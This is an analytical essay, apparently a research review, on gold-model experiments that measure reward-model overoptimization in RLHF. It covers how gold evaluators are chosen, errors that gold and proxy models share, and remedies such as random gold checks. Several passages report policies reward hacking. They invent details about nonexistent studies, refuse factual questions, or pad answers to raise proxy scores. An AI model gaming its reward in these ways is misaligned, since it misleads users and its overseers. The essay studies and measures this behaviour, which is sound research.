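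A model's size is also an unreliable guide to how well it judges. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on hard pairs of translations. It picked the better English-to-Chinese translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. From Chinese to English, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. Whether a model is capable enough to serve as the gold evaluator therefore depends on the task.

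The gold evaluator must also stay fixed. Downloaded weights meet this requirement, but a company can change or withdraw a model that it hosts.

The gold evaluator also has to be practical to query at scale. Aouad and colleagues needed gold scores for 600,000 training responses and about a million test responses. Studies that track a policy during training also need gold scores quickly.

Finally, its judgments have to remain sensible on responses unlike those it learned from, because optimization leads the policy toward such responses.

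These demands conflict. A larger model is usually more capable but takes more computation per response. A generative judge may be more accurate if it writes out its reasoning, but it then generates far more text. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), Angel Raychev, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov chose a gold judge that answers directly to keep the computation feasible, although reasoning made their smaller judges more accurate. Retraining the gold model on the policy's latest responses would help it judge them, but scores from before and after would no longer be comparable. Using a smaller proxy also widens the capability gap between it and the gold model, but makes the experiment less realistic.

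### From one reward model to several

The table compares the gold evaluator's size with that of the largest proxy in each study.

| Study | Gold evaluator | Largest proxy | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | InstructGPT reward model, 6B | 3B | 2 |
| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B | 1.3B | 5 |
| *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, 2025 | AlpacaFarm reward model, 7B | 160M | 44 |
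| Ono and colleagues, 2026, smaller policies | Skywork-Reward, 8B | 1.5B | 5 |
| Ono and colleagues, 2026, larger policies | GPT-4.1 Nano | 3B | Unknown |
| Aouad and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.3-Nemotron, 70B | 4B | 18 |
| *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, 2026 | Two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, 8B each | 1.7B | 5 |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026 | Qwen3 judge, 32B | 14B | 2 |

Gold evaluators have grown, but so have proxies, so the ratio shows no steady trend.

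Researchers first switched from OpenAI's reward model to AlpacaFarm's because only AlpacaFarm's was public. Later groups used benchmark rankings to choose among many public reward models. Ono and colleagues describe the Skywork model they used as one of the best on RewardBench among models that output a score.

The researchers who developed behavior-supported regularization were concerned that results from their gold model might not carry over to real use. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and optimized policies against it. GPT-4o then compared the policies in place of people. Unlike in a gold-model experiment, the final evaluator had not labeled the reward model's training data. But UltraFeedback's labels also come from AI, so the test still involved no human judgments.

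Ono and colleagues switched from Skywork to GPT-4.1 Nano to keep the gold evaluator stronger than their larger proxies, but they don't report a test showing that Skywork had become too weak. The switch also makes it harder to compare policy sizes. On summaries, their method's win rate was 60% with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, judged by Skywork, and 72% with the 2.8-billion-parameter one, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. When GPT-4.1 Nano re-scored the smaller policy, the win rate was 78.5%. The larger policy's apparent advantage disappears when the same model judges both, although the two policies' proxies had learned from different gold evaluators.

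*Rent-Seeking Language Models* averages the scores of two gold models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1. Each model's scores were first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on a common set of responses, since otherwise the model with more widely spread scores would dominate the average. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.925. If the models are equally reliable, about 7.5% of each one's variance is not shared with the other, and averaging reduces that share to less than 4%. On ordinary responses, the average therefore differs little from either model alone. A second gold model is probably more useful as a check, because researchers can repeat an analysis with each model separately, as the paper does for its finding on kinship between policy and proxy.

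The researchers also compared the gold average with other language models on 444 pairs of responses. Two Gemma 4 judges agreed with it on 85% and 86% of the pairs, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed on 87% of the pairs it decided. The two gold models agreed with each other on 91%, but some of that extra agreement may reflect their shared developer rather than accuracy.

### Letting each model be gold in turn

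Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used more than one gold model. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each larger set of reversed labels included the smaller ones, so if two models had 10% and 15% of their labels reversed, for example, their labels would differ on 5% of the pairs.

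Any of the ten reward models can serve as gold, with each of the other nine as a proxy, which makes 90 gold-proxy pairs. Covering them takes only ten PPO policies, one optimized against each reward model, because every reward model can score the outputs of all ten policies. The researchers did the same with best-of-*n*.

To compare results across gold models, they divided the gain from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself with the same settings:

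$$\text{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_{\text{init}})}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_{\text{init}})},$$

where $J$ is the average gold score. They call this the normalized drop ratio, although a value of 1 means that nothing was lost. If optimizing the gold model raises its score by 1.2 and optimizing the proxy raises it by 0.9, the ratio is 0.75. The gold model's unit and zero point cancel out.

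Wen and colleagues found that the choice of gold model determined whether overoptimization appeared. When the gold model was trained on unaltered labels, the gold score hardly fell as best-of-*n* moved further from the initial policy, but when 15% of its training labels were reversed, the score fell clearly for almost every proxy. They saw this difference between combinations of proxy and gold models that agreed about equally often.

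In this design, the proxy can be trained on clean labels while the gold model is trained on labels that are partly reversed. A policy may then improve by the standard of the clean labels but lose gold score because of the gold model's own mistakes. A falling gold score is normally attributed to the proxy, but here the curve alone isn't enough to tell which model is wrong.

Agreement between two models is the same whichever of them is gold, so it can't explain such differences. It would predict the outcome if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. If a fraction $d$ of any gain in proxy score is then real, the proxy orders a random pair correctly with probability

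$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{d}}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 75% would mean that half the gain is real, and an accuracy of 85% would mean that about 80% of it is. Wen and colleagues found combinations that departed from this relationship. Across all 90 combinations, the rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the normalized drop ratio was 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO.

The ten models share a base model and differ only in their reversed labels, and no gold model is larger than its proxies. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of gold model can matter, but not how much the results would change if a researcher replaced, say, a Skywork model with Nemotron. Those two differ in more ways than the ten models do, but both were trained on data meant to be correct.

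### A generative judge as gold

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov used generative judges as both gold and proxy evaluators for short-story writing, a task where no program can check the answer. They started from LitBench, a dataset that pairs Reddit stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as preferred. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B as a judge on 21,000 pairs, showing it each pair in both orders. On 1,000 held-out pairs, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. People wrote all the stories in those pairs, so the figure doesn't show how well the judge evaluates stories by an optimized policy.

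This gold judge then labeled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories as training data for proxies with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, the researchers trained an *answer-only* judge, which gives a verdict at once, and a *thinking* judge, which writes out its reasoning first. They trained the answer-only judges to imitate the gold labels and the thinking judges by reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the gold verdict. Because the two kinds differ in training method as well as format, the experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

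The researchers trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters using online DPO. For each prompt, the current policy generated two stories, and the proxy compared them in both orders. The researchers dropped pairs for which the two comparisons disagreed, and used the rest to update the policy toward the preferred story with the DPO loss. Unlike ordinary DPO, this method labels new stories throughout training, so the proxy has to evaluate stories from a changing policy.

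Every ten steps, the policy generated stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold judge compared stories from different snapshots, and the researchers fitted Elo ratings to its preferences. Elo ratings are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale, where a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

The thinking judges agreed with the gold labels more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge's agreement from 60% to 83%. But the policies trained with answer-only judges were better in seven of eight matched settings. The table shows the difference between the two policies' highest gold ratings, with a 95% interval, and the win rate that difference implies for the policy trained with the answer-only judge.

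| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead in Elo points | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 (43 to 176) | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 (−32 to 104) | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 (104 to 239) | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 (49 to 241) | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 (−67 to 143) | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 (128 to 488) | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 (158 to 573) | 85% |

Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the stored comparisons, and each policy comes from a single training run, so another random seed could give a different result.

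The policies trained by thinking judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, the rating the policy received from its own thinking judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. In another experiment, a thinking judge saved before the end of its training had 79% accuracy but trained a better policy than the final version, which had 82% accuracy.

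Accuracy may mislead partly because some mistakes matter more than others. A wrong verdict changes the policy more if the pair has a large effect on the DPO update, and the accuracy test uses human-written stories instead of the policy's. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it. They also suggest that the gold judge, which is answer-only too, might share preferences with the answer-only proxies on unfamiliar stories.

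Increasing the size of the proxy judge generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a 14-billion-parameter answer-only judge did almost as well as an 8-billion-parameter policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter one. The largest proxy judges were also the closest in size to the gold judge, so part of this gain may come from their similarity to it.

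A policy could also get high gold ratings despite obvious repetition. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge, 94% of the stories at the policy's peak gold rating had the same opening line. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt cannot detect repetition across prompts.

In a follow-up, the much larger Qwen3-235B compared each policy's snapshot with the highest gold rating in two of the eight settings. The policy trained by the answer-only judge won 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, and it can't establish which kind of judge trains better policies. But it casts doubt on how large the gold judge's preference should be. The gold ratings imply that the answer-only judge's policy would win about 27 of 40 comparisons with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 33 of 40 with the 14-billion-parameter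 ones, but it won 17 and 25 under Qwen3-235B. The expected counts are rough because they come from fitted ratings, and Qwen3-235B also had different instructions from the gold judge.

### Scores or verdicts

A gold model that outputs scores needs to evaluate each response only once. For a run with 47 snapshots and 1,000 prompts, that means 47,000 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair of snapshots on every prompt, in both orders, would take about 2.2 million judgments. Fitting ratings makes it possible to skip most of these comparisons, but the ratings then depend on which snapshots are included, so only differences within a set of ratings are meaningful. The combination of a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge peaked at 961 in one of Raychev and colleagues' sets and at 1,488 in another.

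Comparing each response with a fixed reference avoids this problem and needs fewer verdicts, but the win rate becomes less sensitive to reward near 100%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising the win rate from 50% to 60% takes the same gain in reward, 0.41, as raising it from 90% to 93%.

Scores and verdicts can also rank two policies differently. Suppose a new policy scores 0.1 higher than the old one on nine prompts and 2 lower on the tenth. It wins 90% of comparisons, but its average score is 0.11 lower. The average is more informative if the large drop reflects a serious failure, and the win rate is safer if the gold model sometimes gives extreme scores for no good reason.

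Choosing between gold evaluators requires knowing whether the sizes of their score differences are meaningful. Gehrmann points out that reward-model benchmarks mainly test which response a model ranks highest and ignore calibration. A high rank on RewardBench is therefore evidence that a model orders responses well, but not that its average scores, which most gold-model experiments report, are meaningful.

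Generative judges can follow written criteria, such as an instruction not to favor length, and researchers can use a new general-purpose model as a judge without training it as a reward model. But a judge's verdict can depend on the order of the two responses, so each comparison should be run in both orders, which doubles the number of judge calls. A scoring model is therefore usually the more practical gold standard for experiments that trace a whole curve, with a generative judge from another model family as a check.

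### Checks before trusting a gold model

The most direct check is to ask people to compare pairs of responses and see how often the gold model agrees. The pairs should include responses from late in optimization, because agreement on the initial policy's responses is weak evidence of agreement on later ones. With 200 pairs from each stage, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, small enough to detect a large drop in agreement. Wen and colleagues found that a proxy's accuracy predicted PPO results better when the preferred responses in the test pairs ranked high by gold score. A gold model probably needs testing on such responses too, since the optimized policies it has to rank produce them.

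The test prompts should be new. Raychev and colleagues validated the gold judge, the proxies and the policies on the same 1,000 records, and acknowledge that the tests are not independent.

Researchers can also test for specific weaknesses, for example by counting how often the gold model prefers the longer response. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the shorter response won 56% of the preference pairs, so the gold average did not simply reward length. The paper also describes automatic rewrites that remove one feature at a time, such as formatting or a closing summary, and leave the rest unchanged. Scoring a response before and after the rewrite shows how much that feature affects the gold score.

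Another test in the paper used 300 factual questions, some of which suggested a wrong answer. Responses that accepted the wrong answer got about the same proxy scores as those that didn't, but their gold scores were 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. This result is better evidence than parameter counts that the gold models could detect errors the proxies missed.

Re-scoring saved responses with a second evaluator takes little compute and shows whether a ranking depends on the final scorer. When Ono and colleagues did this, the methods ranked in the same order, but their method's lead over ordinary training ranged from 30 points with Gemma 3 to 50 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Re-scoring does not remove the first gold model's influence on the training labels. Testing that influence requires relabeling the pairs with the second model, then retraining the proxy and the policy.

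A gold model that has influenced training needs an independent check. Gehrmann cites Goodhart's law to argue that reward models and evaluation metrics should stay separate. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* illustrates why with an experiment that, for a random 2% of responses, replaced the proxy score with the gold score and subtracted a large penalty if the proxy had overrated the response. The share of the proxy gain that the gold score didn't support fell from 41% to 20%. But Gemma 4 judges, which weren't used in training, preferred the policy to its initial version 67.2% of the time, compared with 66.6% without the intervention.

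Researchers should record the exact version and settings of the gold evaluator, and use it to score a small fixed set of responses at the start and end of the project. If a hosted model's scores for those responses differ more between the two dates than between repeated runs on the same day, the early and late points on a curve are not comparable.

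## Errors that gold and proxy models share

In a gold-model experiment, the gold score is true quality by definition, so the results cannot show when the gold model is wrong. If the proxy shares an error with the gold model, the policy can raise both scores by exploiting it. This is the main artifact of the synthetic setup, and it can distort results in either direction.

### Splitting the gap

Let $\Delta P$ and $\Delta G$ be the gains in proxy and gold score from optimization, and $\Delta H$ the gain in quality as people would judge it, all on one scale. Then

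$$\Delta P - \Delta H = (\Delta P - \Delta G) + (\Delta G - \Delta H).$$

The proxy overstates the improvement by $\Delta P - \Delta H$, which is the sum of the proxy–gold gap, $\Delta P - \Delta G$, and the gold–human gap, $\Delta G - \Delta H$. The experiment measures only the proxy–gold gap. Measuring the gold–human gap takes human judgments, which the setup was designed to avoid. Gao and colleagues named this omission as the main limitation of their work.

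Suppose the gold and proxy models both score bulleted lists too highly, and optimization turns the policy's answers into lists that people like no better than the original prose. In a second hypothetical experiment, the policy starts to open its answers with "I'm not entirely sure". People are indifferent to the phrase, but the proxy scores answers that open with it slightly higher, and a quirk of the gold model makes it score them lower.

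| Case | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Human gain | Proxy–gold gap (measured) | Gold–human gap (not measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models overrate lists | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Only the gold model dislikes hedging | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −0.4 |

In the list example, the plot shows an improvement that people don't see. In the hedging example, the gold curve falls while the proxy curve rises, which looks like typical overoptimization, but people would not notice any loss in quality.

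The hedging case can only happen if the proxy has not learned the gold model's quirk. The proxy is trained on gold labels, so it will usually learn a quirk that affects many training pairs. It won't learn the quirk if the training responses rarely trigger it, or if the proxy is too small.

Gold-model experiments probably understate the gap between proxy score and true quality more often than they overstate it, because the optimizer selects for errors that the two models share. Suppose the proxy's score is $q + s + e_P$ and the gold score is $q + s + e_G$, where $q$ is true quality, $s$ is the shared error, and $e_P$ and $e_G$ are each model's own error. Suppose also that these terms are independent and normally distributed, and that $q$, $s$ and $e_P$ have variances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If best-of-*n* raises the proxy score by 2.0, the gain divides in proportion to the variances, with 1.0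 from quality, 0.4 from the shared error and 0.6 from the proxy's own error. The gold model's own error doesn't affect selection, so it stays at zero on average. The gold score therefore rises by 1.4, and the measured gap is 0.6, while the gap between the proxy score and true quality is 1.0.

A quirk of the gold model, such as a dislike of hedging, breaks the independence assumption because it lowers the gold score for exactly the responses that the proxy favors. The measured gap will therefore usually, though not always, understate the full one.

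### Where shared errors come from

Gold and proxy models share errors partly because the gold model labels the proxy's training data. A proxy trained to reproduce the gold model's ordering also reproduces its mistakes, and a more accurate proxy reproduces more of them. Better proxies therefore narrow the measured gap between the two models without correcting the gold model's mistakes. The other sources of shared error would exist even if the two models had never shared a label.

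**Pretraining.** Reward models start out as language models and keep some of what those models learned. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama by having them score one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the Gemma-based models, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. In one pair that the same developer trained on the same preference data, the Llama version gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love". The underlying language models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words before any reward training.

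Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two shrank during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. In runs that varied the amount of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of the difference, and even then reward models built on Qwen differed from both of the others. Most proxies in gold-model experiments learn from fewer comparisons than that, so they probably keep much of what they inherited from their base models.

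The study covers only one-word answers and a few dimensions of value, and it didn't ask people which ranking was right, so the inherited differences it establishes are not necessarily errors. They still matter for gold-model experiments. If the gold and proxy models both come from Llama, the plot can't show a leaning they share. If they come from different families, their different preferences add to the proxy–gold gap even where people would be indifferent.

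In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same widely used preference dataset. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list format, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and had three people judge each of 100 pairs of answers per feature. For jargon and for vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the judges on more than half the pairs.

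The training data favored the exaggerated features only mildly. When just one of two answers contained jargon, labelers chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, these features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. If the gold model and the source of the proxy's labels both came from such data, they would share this exaggeration.

Lists are a less clear-cut case than they appear in the worked example. Bharadwaj and colleagues found only about 15% disagreement on lists, the lowest of the five features, and *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models all strongly favor lists and bold text. Whether a preference for lists is an error depends on whose judgment the experiment is meant to represent, so jargon and vagueness are safer examples.

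**Similar architecture and ability.** The effect of architecture is hard to isolate, since nearly all of these models are transformers trained on similar text. But models from different companies can still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared judges on preference pairs with known labels. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. A GPT, a Claude and a Grok model were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. By the paper's measure, the three together provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

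Some of that correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. If 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes mistakes on 4% of pairs, the judges will appear to be right 92% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.46, even though their actual errors are uncorrelated. But a few wrong labels would not explain the results on a safety dataset, where the same three judges matched the labels only 71% of the time and their errors correlated at 0.60.

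A gold model's scores also depend on how capable it is relative to the policy. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a judge model marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overstates the accuracy of weaker models, especially related ones, and understates the accuracy of stronger ones. If a policy becomes more capable than the gold model, its gold score could fall even though the policy has not got worse.

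Optimization leads the policy to responses that neither reward model saw in training. A plot of gold and proxy scores shows where the two models disagree about these responses, but it doesn't reveal a mistaken preference that both extend to them in the same way, such as the preference for lists that *Helping or Herding?* describes.

Gold models also have biases of their own. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models that *Rent-Seeking Language Models* uses as gold. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they included an expression of doubt. Adding doubt to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Several of the newer models also penalized long answers. When the researchers padded correct solutions to school math problems from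 about 170 words to 480, these models more often preferred a short wrong solution. The researchers suspect that developers overcorrected for the old preference for length when they curated their data.

### An experiment with three model families

*Rent-Seeking Language Models*, by Wang, Du, Zhang and Song, takes its title from economics, where rent is income earned without a real contribution. The researchers wanted to know what makes up the part of a proxy gain that doesn't reflect real improvement, and whether a policy can more easily exploit a proxy from its own model family.

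The researchers built policies and proxies from Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, all with 1 to 2 billion parameters. For each of 20,000 prompts, the three initial policies generated two responses each, and the researchers ranked all six by the average score of the two gold models. Every proxy was trained on data from this common pool, so none was trained on more text from its own model family than from the others. With equal data, the Qwen proxy was clearly the most accurate. For the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers trained the Qwen proxy on only 3,000 pairs so that its accuracy on held-out pairs matched the Llama proxy's, at 79.8%.

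Qwen and Llama policies were optimized against Qwen and Llama proxies for 600 steps, with three seeds per combination. The share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in gold score was calculated as $1 - \Delta G/\Delta P$. The policies also answered 300 ordinary factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, companies and other things that do not exist. A Gemma model sorted the answers.

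| Policy | Proxy | Gain not backed by gold | Correct on real questions | No answer on real questions | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (initial policy) | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | None (initial policy) | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
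| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The gold score leveled off instead of collapsing. In one run with a Qwen policy and proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, while the unbacked share of the gain grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. Across the main runs, the gold score fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. The researchers credit the KL penalty, and a run with a weaker penalty did decline more. But the policies still ended 112 to 261 nats from where they started, so the penalty constrained them only loosely. The gold score would also plateau if quality fell while shared error rose at the same rate. The outside judges can't rule this out because they compared the final policies with the initial ones, not with the policies at the peak.

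### Inventing details and avoiding answers

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy scored invented details 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations above an honest statement that the item could not be verified, and policies trained against it almost always made things up. Policies trained against the Llama proxy mostly stopped answering factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer. The gold models, by contrast, scored invented details 0.80 to 1.12 standard deviations below honest statements of uncertainty on the initial policies' responses.

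The proxies neither rewarded nor penalized agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion, and this error did not become more common during training. The researchers conclude that policies learn the errors a proxy rewards, and that other unpenalized errors persist without becoming more common.

I would expect this account to hold only loosely, since one result does not fit it.

At the start of training, the Llama proxy also scored the Llama policy's inventions higher than its honest answers, by 0.56 standard deviations, yet that policy ended up inventing much less. The researchers gave the Qwen proxy far less data than the Llama proxy to match their accuracy, so the contrast between the proxies may come from the amount of data as well as from pretraining.

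The factual questions have known answers, so the results don't depend on the gold models' scoring. The Llama policy trained against the Llama proxy had a higher average gold score than at the start of training, but its share of correct answers had fallen from 35% to 2%. The average gold score didn't reflect this drop, and the prompts used to compute it contained few factual questions.

More ordinary features, such as formatting and length, explain part of the unbacked gain. Removing the formatting from responses eliminated 35% of it for the Qwen policy and proxy, but at most 4% under the Llama proxy. Greater length was associated with 14% to 30% of it, depending on the combination of policy and proxy. These figures cover only what the proxy overrates relative to the gold models, so formatting that all of them overrate counts as real improvement.

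### A bonus for relatives

Proxies overrated responses from their own family by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations more than proxies from other families did. This difference was present before any optimization and hardly changed up to best-of-256. It also appeared with either gold model alone.

A bonus that applies equally to all of a policy's responses doesn't change which one scores highest, so the policy can't exploit it by changing what it writes. Under best-of-*n*, the share of the proxy's gain not backed by the gold model differed by at most 2.7 percentage points between same-family and other proxies. Under reinforcement learning at 4 nats, the estimated difference was close to zero, with a 95% interval of about 10 points either way.

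The amount of training data mattered far more. At best-of-64, the unbacked share fell from 42% with 5,000 pairs to 25% with 20,000 and 17% with 80,000. Since the extra pairs had gold labels, some of that fall may have occurred because the proxies learned the gold models' errors along with their better judgments.

### Remedies under outside judges

The researchers tested three remedies on the Qwen policy and proxy. The first subtracted a penalty for length. The second used the lower of the scores from a Qwen and a Llama proxy. The third was the random check described earlier, which gives a response its gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy overrated it by more than a set tolerance.

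The researchers kept the expected fine constant across checking rates. If a response exceeded the tolerance by 0.3, the fine was 15 when they checked 2% of responses and 1.5 when they checked 20%, so the expected fine was 0.3 in both cases. Because the checks bring gold scores into training, the main measure was how often two Gemma 4 judges preferred the final policy's responses to the initial policy's.

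| Remedy | Judges' win rate | Gold score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 1.67 | 424 |
| Length penalty | 60.4% | 1.27 | 152 |
| Lower of two proxies' scores | 61.4% | 1.78 | 728 |
| Gold checks on 2%, heavy fines | 67.2% | 1.72 | 479 |
| Gold checks on 5%, medium fines | 70.9% | 1.71 | 416 |
| Gold checks on 20%, light fines | 71.4% | 1.90 | 504 |
| Gold score for every response | 75.7% | 2.24 | 525 |

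Frequent mild checks worked better than rare severe ones, by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in frequency. Rare large fines probably helped little because a few heavily fined responses dominated each update. Checking 5% of responses without fines gave 68.0%, so the fines seem to account for more of the benefit than the gold scores.

The length penalty may have failed because it was too strong. The researchers had tuned it in runs of 150 steps, where responses stayed near their original length of 240 tokens, but by step 600 responses had shrunk to 152 tokens. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes the broader point that suppressing length everywhere can remove useful content. It cites earlier work in which two length corrections more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

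A study that reported only gold scores would have recommended the two-proxy ensemble. Its gold score was higher than with no remedy, and the unbacked share of the gain fell from 41% to 22%. However, the outside judges put it 5 points below no remedy. The size of that drop is uncertain because there were only two seeds, which varied by about 3 points. Without human judgments, it is also impossible to tell which side was right. The gold models may have overrated the ensemble's much longer responses, or the Gemma judges may have underrated them.

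Outside a simulation, people would have to do the checks. A run of this size produces about 307,000 training responses, so checking 5% of them would take about 15,000 human judgments. People can supply that many, but they don't give scores on the proxy's scale, and developers can't calculate the penalty without such a score.

### What the design cannot show

The two gold models are built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, the same model families as the policies and proxies in all the reinforcement learning runs. One developer trained both gold models using the same process. Averaging their scores removes some of their separate errors, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that ensembling leaves any shared bias in place. OLMo is from a different family than either gold model, but the researchers used it only with best-of-*n*. The Gemma judges are also from a different family, though evidence from Hossain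 and colleagues indicates that this makes them only a partly independent check. No people judged the responses.

The figures of 41% to 66% therefore measure only the gap between proxy and gold scores. For the Qwen policy and proxy, 59% of the gain also appeared in the gold score and 41% did not. If a quarter of that 59% was shared error, people would support only 44% of the gain, and the unsupported share would be 56%. If the gold models instead penalized changes that people like, the unsupported share would be below 41%.

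Estimating the gold–human gap takes human ratings, though perhaps not many. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* starts with a fixed set of responses that several people have rated. If $J$ is the average human rating, $r$ the proxy score with standard deviation $\sigma_r$, and $K$ the KL divergence, the predicted human gain is

$$\Delta H \approx A\sqrt{K} + BK, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(J, r)}{\sigma_r}.$$

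The coefficient $B$ accounts for the relationship weakening or strengthening as the proxy score rises. On held-out responses, the formula with $B$ predicted human gains better than $A\sqrt{K}$ alone.

Researchers could apply the same formula to the gold scores of the same responses and compare the two predictions. Suppose the proxy's correlation is 0.7 with the gold score and 0.4 with human ratings, and $B$ is negligible. At 0.10 nats, the predicted gains are 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations, so more than 40% of the gold gain would be missing from the human ratings. But the method has been checked only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 moves a policy by up to 0.19 nats. Gold scores typically peak at several nats, where researchers still have to ask people to rate the optimized responses.
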